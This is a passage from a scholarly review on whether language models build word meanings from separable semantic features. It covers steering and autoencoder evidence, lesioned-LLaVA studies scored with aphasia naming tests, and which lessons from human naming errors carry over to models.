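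Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reply that the parts that recur have most of the effect. The unstable parts have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable parts also reflect low-dimensional regions that do recur, although each autoencoder divides these regions differently. This is a good reply if the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, but it is less helpful here, because finding the plane that contains "feline" and "domestic" without finding the two axes does not solve the rotation problem.

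The number of parts also affects what each part represents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a part for punctuation marks that splits into separate parts for commas, full stops and question marks. The general part may then disappear, even if the model uses the general category. A part for "domesticated" could likewise split into "pet" and "livestock". Conversely, two properties that often occur together sometimes end up in a single part.

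Absorption is probably the most serious problem for a test based on errors. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an internal feature for words that start with S that does not activate for "short", because a more specific feature for "short" represents that information instead. *SAEBench* (2025) explains that this can happen whenever one property implies another, as being a pig implies being a mammal.

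This happens because training penalises activity. Suppose the hidden state for a cat is the sum of a "feline" direction and a "cat" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. Using a separate part for each direction gives a penalty of 1 + 1, or 2. A single part that points along the sum reproduces the same hidden state with a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore favours a "cat" part that includes the feline direction, and a "feline" part that is active for lions and pumas but not for cats. A researcher who switched off the "feline" part while the model was naming a cat would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the model stores "cat" as a whole.

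### What happened when researchers swapped a concept or a property

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it finds opposites in several languages. If the model represents the word, the relation and the language separately, then replacing "small" with "hot" should change the answer from "large" to "cold", while replacing "opposite" with "synonym" should change it to something like "little". A review of the paper reports that swapping the word, the relation or the language worked well in each case. The synonym swap needed about four times the normal activity, and this amount was roughly the same across languages. These results are impressive evidence that the model separates a word from what it does with that word. But the swaps don't divide the meaning of "small" itself, so a supporter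 of holistic concepts could accept them.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) added or removed parts of the models that represent relations such as opposites and synonyms, and compared the effects with those of changing the same number of random parts. The effects were strong only in Llama 3.1. GPT-2 showed almost none, and the results for Pythia were unstable. Opposites gave the largest effects and synonyms generally the smallest. But the experiment measured whether a probe classified the relation differently, which is less informative than whether the model produced a different word.

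Language models may have components that specifically produce opposites. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes attention heads (units within a model's attention modules) that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". Such a head keeps most of a word's meaning and reverses one property. That property is temperature for "hot" and direction for "north", so the head isn't specific to either.

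Facts about cities provide a closer parallel to the animals, because one city has several properties at once. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one property of an entity and leave the rest unchanged. For example, giving Paris the country of Tokyo should make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Copying the whole hidden state from another city brings all its properties along, and *MIB* (2025) reports that this fails the test. Distributed alignment search does better. It learns which part of the hidden state to copy by training on the intended answers, and it found a meaningful signal in the middle layers. Because of this training, its success counts as evidence only on cities and prompts it hasn't seen.

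In a summary of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic describes patterns in Claude that many tasks can share. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Anthropic says the patterns play little part in fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. Ordinary naming may therefore not depend on them, and if it doesn't, editing them would show little about why a model says "lion" for "cat".

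### Controls

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) sets out three requirements that also apply to word errors. Adding a component should produce the effect, suppressing it should remove the effect, and matched random components should do neither.

Pushing the hidden state in a random direction by the same amount is a weak control by itself. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.014. A random push therefore moves the hidden state only about 1.4% as far along "domesticated" as a push aimed at that property, and almost any direction taken from real words will have a larger effect. A stronger control is an equal push along another real property, such as large–small.

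Changing one feature can also change unrelated properties, so experiments need to measure those properties separately. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a finding that changing the gender of a character in GPT-2-XL's stories could also change the character's profession. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) checked for side effects of changing a verb's tense by testing whether the verb's aspect (for example, whether an action is ongoing) stayed the same and whether the text was still fluent.

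A direction should also work for words that weren't used to find it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) built vectors that steer a model towards a chosen word. For nine target words, the average steering score was 0.42 on the concept used to build the vector, but 0.20 on related concepts and 0.24 on unrelated ones. A vector that works on one word can easily be specific to it.

Finally, an edit might promote certain output words without changing how the model represents what is true. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by letting either of two arbitrary labels stand for the correct answer. An edit that changes the model's representation of what is correct should favour whichever label stands for the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edits on average favoured the same label under both assignments, by 1.4 points under one and 0.8 under the other. Without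 the edits, the model followed the assignment 93% of the time, so it could use the labels as instructed.

### A test with words

A good test for words would use items where the predicted error isn't also the nearest word. These are possible items:

| Correct word | Property to change | Word that differs mainly in that property | Closer rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | domestic to wild | wolf | cat |
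| pig | domestic to wild | boar | cow |
| sheep | adult to young | lamb | goat |
| king | male to female | queen | prince |

Before the test, the researchers would measure distances in the model and drop any item whose rival wasn't closer. They would find the "wild" direction from sentences about other animals, such as goats in a barn and goats on a cliff far from people, so that no test word helped define it. Then they would ask the model to translate the French word *chien*, which gives it the meaning of "dog" without the English word. In a middle layer, they would push the hidden state at that word's position in the "wild" direction.

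*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) recommends making the smallest change that gives the property a chosen value. For a linear probe with weights *β* that currently reads *y*, the smallest change that makes it read *y*\* is

$$h' = h+\frac{y^*-y}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta$$

The main measurement would be the change in the log odds of "wolf" over "cat". The researchers could measure this without pushing the feature so far that "wolf" becomes the top answer, since a push that large may damage other things. They would also ask whether the animal lives with people, expecting the answer to change, and whether it barks, expecting the answer to stay the same. For the question about living with people, they would use A for yes and B for no, then swap the letters.

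Researchers would first write down predictions as specific as those in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which states the verb forms a feature should promote and the kind of subject that should activate it.

| Position | "Wild" push on "dog" | The same push on other words | Comparison with ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reveal features | "wolf" gains on "cat" | "boar" gains on "cow"; "table" stays the same | Models whose errors follow the product rule show the effect |
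| Similarity is enough | "cat" gains at least as much as "wolf" | The replacement depends on each word's neighbours | Distance predicts both kinds of error |
| Errors alone cannot decide | Either result is possible | Either result is possible | Models with similar confusion tables can respond differently |

The last column requires several models. With 12 test items, a reasonable threshold would be for the predicted word to gain on its rival in at least 10. If each item were a coin toss, that would happen about 2% of the time.

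The layer affects what a success means. If the change works only at the last hidden state, the words have a factorial arrangement, which is compatible with the similarity view. If it also works in the middle layers, and the answers about barking and living with people come out as predicted, the model can reasonably be said to have a separable component for "domesticated". *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) suggests also checking whether a component that seems to carry category membership responds to things that are similar but outside the category.

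A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because absorption or a poor probe could have led the researchers to the wrong component. They could repeat the test with directions from contrasting sentences, from a regularised probe and from two autoencoders with different random seeds. If "cat" still gained as much as "wolf" in every test, it would be hard to maintain that the model uses a separate "domesticated" feature to choose between dogs and wolves.

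## Naming errors in deliberately damaged models

Several studies from 2026 damage language models unselectively, as a stroke damages a brain, and then score them with tests made for people with aphasia. This differs from pushing a hidden state towards "wild", where the researcher picks the property in advance. The studies provide the most direct comparison so far between a model's wrong words and a patient's. Their results bear on semantic features only indirectly, because the researchers mostly wanted to simulate patients or to learn how models work.

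The main test is the 175-picture Philadelphia Naming Test. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang and colleagues gave it to LLaVA and asked for one-word answers. They kept only the 158 pictures that the intact model named correctly, so that damage would be the only cause of later errors, and scaled the results up to 175 for comparison with patients.

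### What the damage does

Each damaged copy of LLaVA has noise in one of its 40 layers. The parts that process the picture and the output vectors stay intact. Within the chosen layer, the researchers picked between 10% and 100% of the 5,120 hidden-state positions at random and changed every weight *w* attached to them:

$$w' = w\,(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise level *σ* ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. This is a lot of noise, since about 18% of the affected weights change sign even at 1.1, and about 31% do at 2.0. Forty layers, ten proportions and ten noise levels make 4,000 settings. Running each setting with 50 sets of random numbers produced 200,000 damaged copies.

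The mildest damage left 96.5% of answers correct and the worst left 0.6%. In between, semantic errors tended to appear first, and non-words and failures to answer took over as the damage increased. This order looks like meaning breaking down piece by piece, but distance predicts it too. Take the earlier example of a similarity space, where "lion" is 0.5 from "cat" and "table" is 1.3 away, and increase the noise in the hidden state:

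| Noise | "lion" outscores "cat" | "table" outscores "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 26% |

With little noise, a neighbour like "lion" is over 30 times as likely as an unrelated word like "table" to score higher than "cat". With a lot of noise, it is only about one and a half times as likely, and the vocabulary contains far more unrelated words than neighbours. So the order in which error types appear doesn't favour the view that the model builds meanings from features.

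### What a search through 4,000 settings allows

For each of 278 patients, Yang and colleagues looked for a damaged copy that gave about the same number of responses in each of the seven classes. They allowed a difference of up to two standard deviations of the change in scores between tests, which they calculated from 156 people who had taken the test twice. They found a copy that matched in all seven classes for 79.5% of the patients, and in at least six for 97.8%.

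A search this large can find matches by luck. If a copy had only one chance in a thousand of matching a given patient, 4,000 independent tries would still produce a match 98% of the time. Similar settings give similar results, so the real search had fewer independent tries than that, but it also kept the best of 50 runs. The supplement to the paper shows how much the selection matters:

| Which copy represents the patient | At least six classes match | All seven match |
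|---|---|---|
| Best setting, best of 50 runs | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best setting within a single run | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| Best setting, median of 50 runs | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% | |
| One random setting | 13.4% | |

The third row gives the fairest estimate of how well a particular kind of damage fits a particular patient. The fit is still well above that of a random setting, so chance alone doesn't explain the match.

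The tolerances are also generous. For neologisms, the allowed difference was about 23 responses, and the average patient produced only 14, so a copy that never produced a neologism would match the average patient on that class. Noise was also chosen partly because it fit the patients better than the alternatives. In a trial with 81 patients, adding noise matched all seven classes for 36.5% of them, while two ways of deleting weights did so for 26.5% and 6.7%. Choosing the method by its fit is sensible for building a simulator, but it makes the final percentage less surprising.

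To test whether the matches were due to luck, the researchers used a Monte Carlo test, which compares results with many random simulations. They drew five real settings at random and measured how often at least one matched a patient in six or more classes, then did the same with five made-up profiles. The real settings succeeded 34.9% of the time and the made-up ones 25.8%, a ratio of 1.35. They conclude that the model reproduces how the error types occur together in patients, not only how common each type is.

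This reply doesn't deal with the search, because it compares five draws with five draws, and nobody ran the made-up profiles through a search of 4,000. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the main text and the supplement describe the made-up profiles differently. According to the main text, they came from drawing each class separately. But a patient's seven counts always add up to 175, and seven separate draws usually won't, so the made-up profiles are at a disadvantage unrelated to language. According to the supplement, they came from a normal distribution that keeps the correlations between classes. That would keep the total at 175, but a normal distribution gives negative counts for rare errors. When the test required only five matching classes, the real settings had no advantage (62.7% against 63.4%).

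Even a good match reveals little about what is wrong inside the copy. For one patient, the best single run had noise in 30% of layer 34, while the setting with the best median had noise in 10% of layer 10. Both matched the patient to within the tolerance in at least six classes. Damaging random positions also gave nearly the same results as damaging the ones most active during naming. Very different damage can therefore lead to the same errors, as the third position implies. This makes it hard to work backwards from a patient's errors to one particular setting, an approach the same group has pursued in a companion study.

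### Do the same pictures cause the same errors?

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, by Yang and colleagues, compares LLaVA and patients picture by picture, because a model could make as many semantic errors as a patient but on different pictures. The patients were 88 people who had taken the naming test in 1,007 sessions as part of treatment studies. For each class of response, the researchers ranked the pictures by how often patients gave that response, did the same for the damaged copies of LLaVA, and correlated the two rankings.

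| Response | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Mixed error | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Non-word that sounds like the target | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Semantic error | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Sound-alike word | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Other non-word (neologism) | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

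This test is much harder than matching seven totals, so passing it for correct answers is meaningful. The result for semantic errors is weaker, because a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking, and the difficulty of the pictures alone might produce it. Pictures that are hard for both patients and LLaVA, such as stethoscopes and microscopes, lead to more errors of every kind, so semantic errors could correlate even if patients and LLaVA never produced the same wrong word. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation for the non-words, and I see no reason it wouldn't apply to the semantic errors.

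A simple check would be to divide the semantic errors on each picture by all the errors on that picture, and correlate those shares instead.

Some of the model's errors aren't due to damage, because this study, unlike the one of whole profiles, kept the pictures that the intact model gets wrong. One is celery, which the damaged copies named correctly less than 1% of the time and patients 39% of the time. The copies made a semantic error on it 46% of the time. Leaving out the 13 pictures on which the model's and patients' errors were least similar raises the correlation for correct answers from 0.50 to 0.56, but leaving out the worst disagreements would normally raise a correlation.

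The researchers also identified the most common error on each picture for the patients and for the model. On 117 pictures, both most often failed to respond. On the rest, their most common errors never matched. This mismatch has little to do with meaning, because the patients' most common error on those pictures was usually a non-word and rarely a semantic error. Patients who can't name a stethoscope often produce something like a garbled version of the word, and LLaVA usually doesn't.

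The most worrying result is in a supplementary note, where Yang and colleagues also damaged four smaller models using different software. The models' correct answers correlated with the patients' at 0.21 to 0.27, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the finding isn't limited to LLaVA. But each correlation is the highest from roughly 3,000 settings. With 175 pictures, the highest of 3,000 independent correlations between unrelated rankings would be about 0.27. The settings aren't independent, so chance would usually produce a lower maximum, but correlations selected this way are weak support.

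In those runs, semantic errors made up about 0.01% of responses or less, and in three of the four models at least 65% of responses were unrelated words. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, because the original LLaVA behaved the same way when the researchers ran it through the new software. They conclude that the software explains the difference. So how often a damaged model makes semantic errors seems to depend heavily on implementation details that presumably have nothing to do with how it represents meaning. Researchers need to identify those details before they base a theory of meaning on these errors.

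### Does a text model know how words sound?

Yang and colleagues predicted the two lowest correlations. LLaVA has no stage that assembles sounds, so they expected no agreement about which pictures lead to sound-alike words or neologisms. They treat the result as independent evidence that people have such a stage. But the same group already knew that this model rarely makes sound-alike errors, so the prediction wasn't blind.

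The contrast is also less sharp than "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The intervals for semantic errors and sound-alike words overlap. When the damage was in layer 19, the correlation for sound-alike words rose to 0.27, equal to the best result from the smaller models. Even allowing for the choice among 40 layers, a correlation that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

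Labelling mistakes may also have hidden some agreement. A second neural network, trained on 3,160 answers that experts had classified, sorted the model's answers into classes. It agreed with the experts 89% of the time, but the reported test also covers 3,160 answers, so the figure is too high unless each answer was left out of training when it was tested. When Yang and colleagues later applied the naming test's own rule for similar sound, 37% of the answers labelled as similar-sounding words failed, mostly because they weren't real words. Adding random labelling mistakes at a rate of 15% didn't change the picture-by-picture results, but the mistakes in this class are more frequent and aren't random.

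In the same rescoring, 7.6% of all responses were non-words related in sound to the target, which seems to contradict the claim that the model has no phonology. However, the rule for counting a non-word as related is lenient, because sharing a first sound, a last sound or a stressed vowel is enough. Only about a third of these non-words kept at least half of the target's sounds, and it is hard to say how many would qualify by chance without a comparison against randomly chosen targets.

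Spelling could explain the rest, as it could with "buttercup" for "butterfly". The paper's example of a sound-alike error, "pair" for "pear", is a mistake no patient could make in a spoken test, because the two words sound identical.

A model trained on text can still have information about how words sound. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it begins a line of verse, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Whether LLaVA has information about sound that affects its errors is an open question. One could test this with words that resemble the correct name in spelling or sound but not both. For a picture of a chair, "choir" is close in spelling and "bear" is close in sound. If damage made "bear" more likely than the names of other animals, spelling would be a poor explanation.

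Theories of meaning should treat mixed errors as semantic errors. Of the mixed errors that met the rule for similar sound, 99.6% did so because of a single shared sound at the beginning or end of the word. "Pencil" for "pen" is probably a semantic error that happens to start with the same letters.

### Where in the model semantic errors arise

A model might store meanings in certain layers if damaging those layers produced semantic errors and damaging others didn't. The studies differ on which layers these are.

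*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used the same LLaVA model and noise formula. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) used five text-only models of about a billion parameters and set weights to zero instead of adding noise.

| Study | Model and damage | Where semantic errors are commonest | Early layers |
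|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, whole profiles | LLaVA, noise of 1.1 to 2.0 | Layers 17 to 29 of 40 | Most fragile |
| Fridriksson and colleagues | LLaVA, noise from 0.1 upwards | Layers 8 to 20 of 40 | Fairly robust |
| Roll and colleagues | Small text models, deleted weights | First half of the layers | Most necessary |

The first two rows are the hardest to reconcile because they come from the same model. The most likely explanation is a difference in noise strength. Damage causes semantic errors only if it is strong enough to prevent the right word but weak enough to let the model produce another sensible one. Errors in an early layer pass through all the later ones, so strong noise there usually leads to no answer or a non-word. At that strength, semantic errors appear only when the noise is in later layers, where the model can tolerate more of it. With weaker noise, the model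 tolerates damage to the early layers, and damage to the middle layers is in the range that causes semantic errors.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one finding from the picture-by-picture study supports it. Yang and colleagues measured how flat the model's probabilities were just before each answer by dividing the geometric mean of the ten highest probabilities by their ordinary mean. The result is 1 if all ten are equal and close to 0 if one dominates. It averaged 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.59 for unrelated words and 0.83 for neologisms. This order held whether the damage was in early, middle or late layers. On this evidence, the choice of layer mainly affects how much a given amount of noise flattens the probabilities, and the flatness largely determines the type of error. A layer that produces many semantic errors when damaged may therefore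 be moderately sensitive to noise rather than a place where meanings are stored.

In the same study, the model's semantic errors agreed best with the patients' when the damage was in layer 35. This agreement measures whether the errors fall on the same pictures, rather than how often they occur, so it can peak in a layer where semantic errors are fairly rare.

The results of Roll and colleagues also differ for other reasons. Each layer of these models adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so deleting weights removes one contribution and leaves the rest, while strong noise adds a large wrong contribution. This may be why deleting one layer's weights in a model with 7 billion parameters had no detectable effect on its text, whereas noise in a single layer of LLaVA can ruin nearly every answer.

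The scoring is also different. The models responded to 20 written prompts, such as requests to describe a scene or repeat a phrase, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the text for 21 symptoms. In a free description, the scorer has to guess which word the damaged model was going to produce before it can call something a semantic error. That judgment is much less secure than scoring "corn" for a picture of peas, where the target is known.

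Roll and colleagues also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the profile study about how human the damage looks. Their models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of texts, compared with 10.9% for people, and had trouble finding words in 0.3%, compared with 22.2%. None of the 255 model texts fitted the pattern of a classic aphasia syndrome, while 50 of the 306 human texts did. When they selected for resemblance, they did find model profiles that resembled particular kinds of aphasia. The profile study selected the best match for every patient, which helps explain the disagreement.

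Fridriksson and colleagues tried to link the model's errors to brain damage. They used patient data to fit a formula that predicts damage in 24 brain regions from a person's error counts, then applied it to the error counts of damaged copies of LLaVA. In 67% of 1,987 settings, the predicted damage was more similar to that of the five patients with the most similar errors than to that of random patients. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

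This test probably doesn't reveal much about LLaVA. If someone invented a plausible set of error counts without using a model, the formula would still return the typical brain damage of people who make such errors, and the five most similar patients would have roughly that damage. The test should therefore come out above chance for almost any counts within the human range. It confirms that patients' errors carry some information about their lesions, and that LLaVA's counts aren't too far outside the human range. Fridriksson and colleagues say that the resemblance doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

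### Which word replaced which

The scoring in all these studies can't show whether a model uses semantic features, because it counts "wolf", "cat" and "kennel" for a dog as the same kind of error. The studies report only a few of the wrong words, such as "corn" for peas. Peas and corn are both small, edible and sold in tins, but they differ in colour and shape. Accounts based on features, links or distances can all explain this error after the fact.

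The noise also isn't specific to any property, so, as with the four animals, the same errors could come from a code with a "domestic" component or from one without it.

Still, the existing answers contain more information than anyone has used. The 200,000 damaged copies made 864,727 semantic errors and 352,637 mixed ones, or about six per copy. Each copy names all the pictures with the same damaged weights. If those weights happen to push hidden states away from "domestic", the push should affect several animals at once. That suggests a way to rescore the answers:

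1. Take lists of features that people wrote for other purposes, like those that Lampe and colleagues used for human errors.
2. For each wrong word, record which features of the target it lacks and which it adds.
3. Count how often two errors by the same copy change the same property.
4. Compare this with pairs of errors by different copies that had the same setting but different random numbers.

Six errors make 15 pairs, so there would be at least three million pairs. The comparison in step 4 keeps the layer and the amount of noise the same, and using the same pairs of pictures would also keep the targets the same. The researchers would have to discard pairs with two identical wrong words, because a damaged model may repeat the same word whatever the picture shows.

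If meanings are combinations of properties, damaged copies of a model that produce "wolf" for a dog should be unusually likely to produce "boar" for a pig. If only the distance between meanings matters, the first error should not help predict which of the pig's neighbours replaces it. A link between the two errors would support a factorial arrangement of meanings, but it wouldn't establish separable components, because random damage can happen to shift meanings towards "wild" even in a model that never uses that property separately.

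Retraining could provide a similar test. Yang and colleagues suggest retraining damaged models on selected pictures, as a therapist would with a patient, and they cite work by Wang and colleagues in which retraining the surviving parts of a damaged language model restored some of its abilities. To test for features, researchers could check whether retraining also corrects errors on pictures that were left out of it. Suppose a damaged model confuses dogs with wolves and pigs with boars. If practice with dogs also corrects the errors with pigs, but not an equally common confusion that involves some other property, dogs and pigs probably share something that the damage affected.

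The probabilities would be even more useful than the words. Yang and colleagues recorded the ten highest probabilities before each answer to measure flatness, but that measure does not depend on which tokens the probabilities belong to. If researchers also had the tokens, they could test the product rule for double errors on individual pictures, including those the model still names correctly. They could also check whether the probability of "wolf" rises relative to that of "cat" before either word replaces "dog". Yang and colleagues plan to release classifications and measures of the distribution's shape, which would not be enough for these tests without the words.

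## Which human evidence carries over to language models

The studies of damaged models borrowed a test and its scoring from aphasia research, but they relied less on the arguments psycholinguists use to draw conclusions about the mind from word errors. Those arguments depend on facts about people, some of which don't hold for a language model.

### Where a semantic error starts

Caramazza and Hillis (1990), in *Where do semantic errors come from?*, studied two people with brain damage, RGB and HW, who made semantic errors when they spoke but not when they wrote. Caramazza (1997), in *How Many Levels of Processing Are There in Lexical Access?*, concludes that the fault had to lie between the meaning and the spoken word. HW read "pirate" aloud as "money", then correctly described someone who "has a thing over its eye" and wants your gold. RGB read "pharmacist" as "drugs", then said that he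 gives you your prescriptions. Both understood words almost perfectly, so their meanings were intact, and they pronounced the wrong words normally.

KE is the opposite case, because his semantic errors were much the same in every task. Goldrick and Rapp, in *A restricted interaction account (RIA) of spoken word production* (2002), compare him with PW, a patient with good comprehension. PW named 72% of pictures correctly and made semantic errors on 19%, but he was right 95% of the time when judging whether a spoken word matched a picture, just below the range for healthy people. KE named 56% of pictures correctly and made semantic errors on 38%, and his figures for understanding spoken words were almost the same (58% and 40%). After checking how consistently the same items went wrong, Hillis and colleagues rejected the possibility that KE had several separate faults that happened to be equally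 bad.

PW's and KE's errors also differed in how much they sounded like the right words. PW's semantic errors shared 22% of their sounds with the right word. To estimate chance overlap, Goldrick and Rapp shuffled the errors and right words of three patients into random pairs 5,000 times. The average overlap was 12.9%, and no shuffle reached 22%. KE's errors shared 12.4%, which is no more than chance, after a small correction because words in the same category sound slightly alike. Sound apparently affects which word a speaker retrieves, but not the meaning the speaker starts from.

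Caramazza gives the usual feature explanation of retrieval faults, in which the speaker uses the available word that best fits the meaning. He adds that features activate spoken words and written words separately, so the substitute may differ between speech and writing. When PW saw a picture of tweezers, he said "pliers", wrote "needle", and then said "pliers" again.

Caramazza admits that whole concepts could produce the same errors, if a speaker who can't find a word goes back and picks a related concept. He finds that explanation strained, mostly because the lemma, which speech and writing share, has no role in explaining the errors. That is an objection to lemmas, so someone who believes in whole concepts could drop the lemma, link each concept directly to a spoken and a written word, and still explain PW's answers.

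### The same item, tested four ways

LLaVA produces only text, so it has no counterpart to RGB's good writing and poor speech. The argument doesn't need speech, though. It needs tasks that have some steps in common and differ in others, such as these:

| Task | Requires reading the picture | Requires producing "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Name a picture of a cat | Yes | Yes |
| Name the animal that a definition describes | No | Yes |
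| Answer A for "cat" or B for "lion", given the picture | Yes | No |
| Translate the French word *chat* | No | Yes |

If the model fails only when there is a picture, it has probably misread the picture. If it can answer A but can't produce "cat" in the other three tasks, it is failing to retrieve the word. If it fails all four tasks, either its meaning for "cat" is faulty or it never learned the word. Dai and Fan used the same logic when they asked for the same count in different formats.

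Each task needs a fresh prompt, because once a model has answered "lion", that word is part of its input and it may go on to define a lion, whereas HW could say "money" and still describe a pirate. The scores also need adjusting, because a model that guesses between A and B is right half the time. The log odds of the right answer over the wrong one are a better measure than the percentage correct.

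The method of checking the same items across tasks carries over easily to language models. If a model fails 20% of items in each of two tasks for unrelated reasons, it should fail about 4% of items in both. A much higher figure suggests a common cause, but that cause may be that rare words are hard in every task, so researchers would have to compare words of similar frequency.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may have learned *chat* and "cat" as a pair, with no stage of meaning between them. Theories of human naming generally put such a stage between the picture and the word, so it is reasonable to assume that naming and comprehension in people both depend on it. Researchers can test whether a model's translation and picture naming share a representation by copying a hidden state from the translation prompt into the naming prompt. If the model then calls a picture of a dog a cat,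 the two tasks share at least the representation that was copied. Dumas and colleagues' patching experiments on translation make a shared concept plausible, but they don't establish it for pictures.

Researchers can cause a pure retrieval failure in a model, which no neurologist could do in a patient, by blocking the token "cat" after the last hidden state. If "cat", "lion" and "table" have scores of 5, 4 and 1, the softmax then gives "lion" 95% and "table" 5%, while the model's representation of the cat is unchanged. The words that replace "cat" would be a useful comparison for the errors of a damaged model. If damage mostly produces the same words, there is no reason to think that it removed a property.

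### Competition, and probabilities that have to add up to one

People take longer to name pictures when related words are active, as Vigliocco and colleagues found with body parts and clothing. Psycholinguists disagree about whether this happens because words compete for selection. Levelt and colleagues think it does. In their theory, a word's chance of being selected at each step is its share of the total activation. If "cat" has an activation of 2 and "dog" has 1, the chance of selecting "cat" is two thirds at each step, and selection takes 1.5 steps on average. If the activation of "dog" rises to 2, the chance falls to a half and the average rises to 2 steps, so "dog" slows the speaker down even when the speaker correctly says "cat".

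Alternatively, the speaker might select the first word to reach a fixed level of activation. A highly active "dog" then doesn't affect how quickly "cat" reaches that level, so the delay must have another cause, such as the effort of holding back a word that is ready to be spoken. A highly active "dog" doesn't slow selection in Dell's model either, because the model always selects the most active word after a fixed time. Caramazza's model is somewhere in between, because words have to reach a threshold but also inhibit one another on the way.

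For people, this is a question about how the brain works, and measurements of naming time are relevant to it. A language model has no comparable naming time. LLaVA, for example, puts every token through the same 40 layers. Researchers can measure a word's probability instead, but the softmax makes words compete for probability whatever happens in the rest of the model. Suppose the only options are "cat", with a score of 5, and "dog", with a score of 3. "Cat" then has a probability of 88%. If the score of "dog" rises to 4, the probability of "cat" falls to 73%, although its own score hasn't changed. The probability of "cat" would fall by the same amount if the other option were "table" with the same scores, even in a model whose output vectors were random numbers.

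Suppose, then, that a researcher mentions a dog in the prompt and the probability of "cat" goes down. In a person, a comparable slowdown would need explaining. In a model, arithmetic may be the whole explanation. A better measure compares "cat" with a neutral word:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{table})}=s_{\text{cat}}-s_{\text{table}}$$

Here *s* is a word's score before the softmax. This quantity doesn't include the score of "dog", so if mentioning a dog lowers it, something before the softmax has suppressed "cat". That would be real interference, but it wouldn't be strong evidence about meaning, because a model learns from text which words tend to follow a mention of a dog. In many sentences "cat" is one of them, and the mention would then make "cat" more likely.

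### Model errors that only look like slips of meaning

Healthy people make more naming errors when they are tired or hurried, and Lampe and colleagues obtained their errors by hurrying people. Patients make naming errors because of an injury. Noise in a model's weights is a rough counterpart to injury, but models have no counterpart to fatigue or time pressure. An intact model's errors therefore have other causes, and several of these produce words that a clinician would score as semantic errors.

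The simplest is random sampling. Many systems divide every score by a number called the temperature, *T*, before applying the softmax, so that a word's probability is proportional to $e^{s_w/T}$. For scores of 5, 4 and 1, this gives:

| Temperature | cat | lion | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 8% |

As the temperature rises, the related word gains probability first and the unrelated one later. Yang and colleagues found roughly the same pattern as they increased the damage to LLaVA. But the model in this example ranks "cat" first at every temperature. Researchers can exclude these sampling errors by always taking the top token, or by recording probabilities instead of answers.

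The product rule for double errors holds at any temperature, because temperature divides all the log odds by the same number. But many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can break the rule. In the earlier example of an intact model naming a cat, "wolf" had a probability of 1.4%. A system that kept only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 95% would never produce "wolf", and a researcher might conclude that double errors are impossible.

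Tokenisation can create a semantic error by dividing a name's probability among its written forms. Suppose a model gives 30% to "cat", 25% to "Cat" and 45% to "lion". The top token is "lion", although the model gives the right animal 55% in total. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to write each name solves this. A shared first token could turn "butterfly" into "buttercup", but it can also turn "blackberry" into "blackcurrant", which a clinician would score as an error of meaning. Testing only names that are single tokens avoids this problem.

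Missing knowledge is harder to rule out. A model that never learned the word "puma" may call a puma a lion, as a child might. KE had an MBA and had been a senior manager, so we can safely assume that he once knew the everyday words he got wrong. An intact model has no earlier, healthier version to compare it with. If it fails all four tasks, it may never have learned the meaning, whereas the same failure in a patient would suggest that the meaning was lost. Researchers could try many wordings of each question and drop any item that the model never gets right.

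Finally, a model that confuses a cat with a lion when naming a picture may have misread the picture, because the two animals look alike. Studies of people have the same problem, but some of their best examples avoid it. HW's "money" for "pirate" involved no picture. WMA, an Italian patient whom Caramazza describes, saw a picture of peppers, wrote "tomato" and said "artichoke", which looks very little like a pepper. For models, the definition and translation tasks use no pictures. Researchers who want to use pictures can choose related objects that look different.

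### What frequency and context already explain

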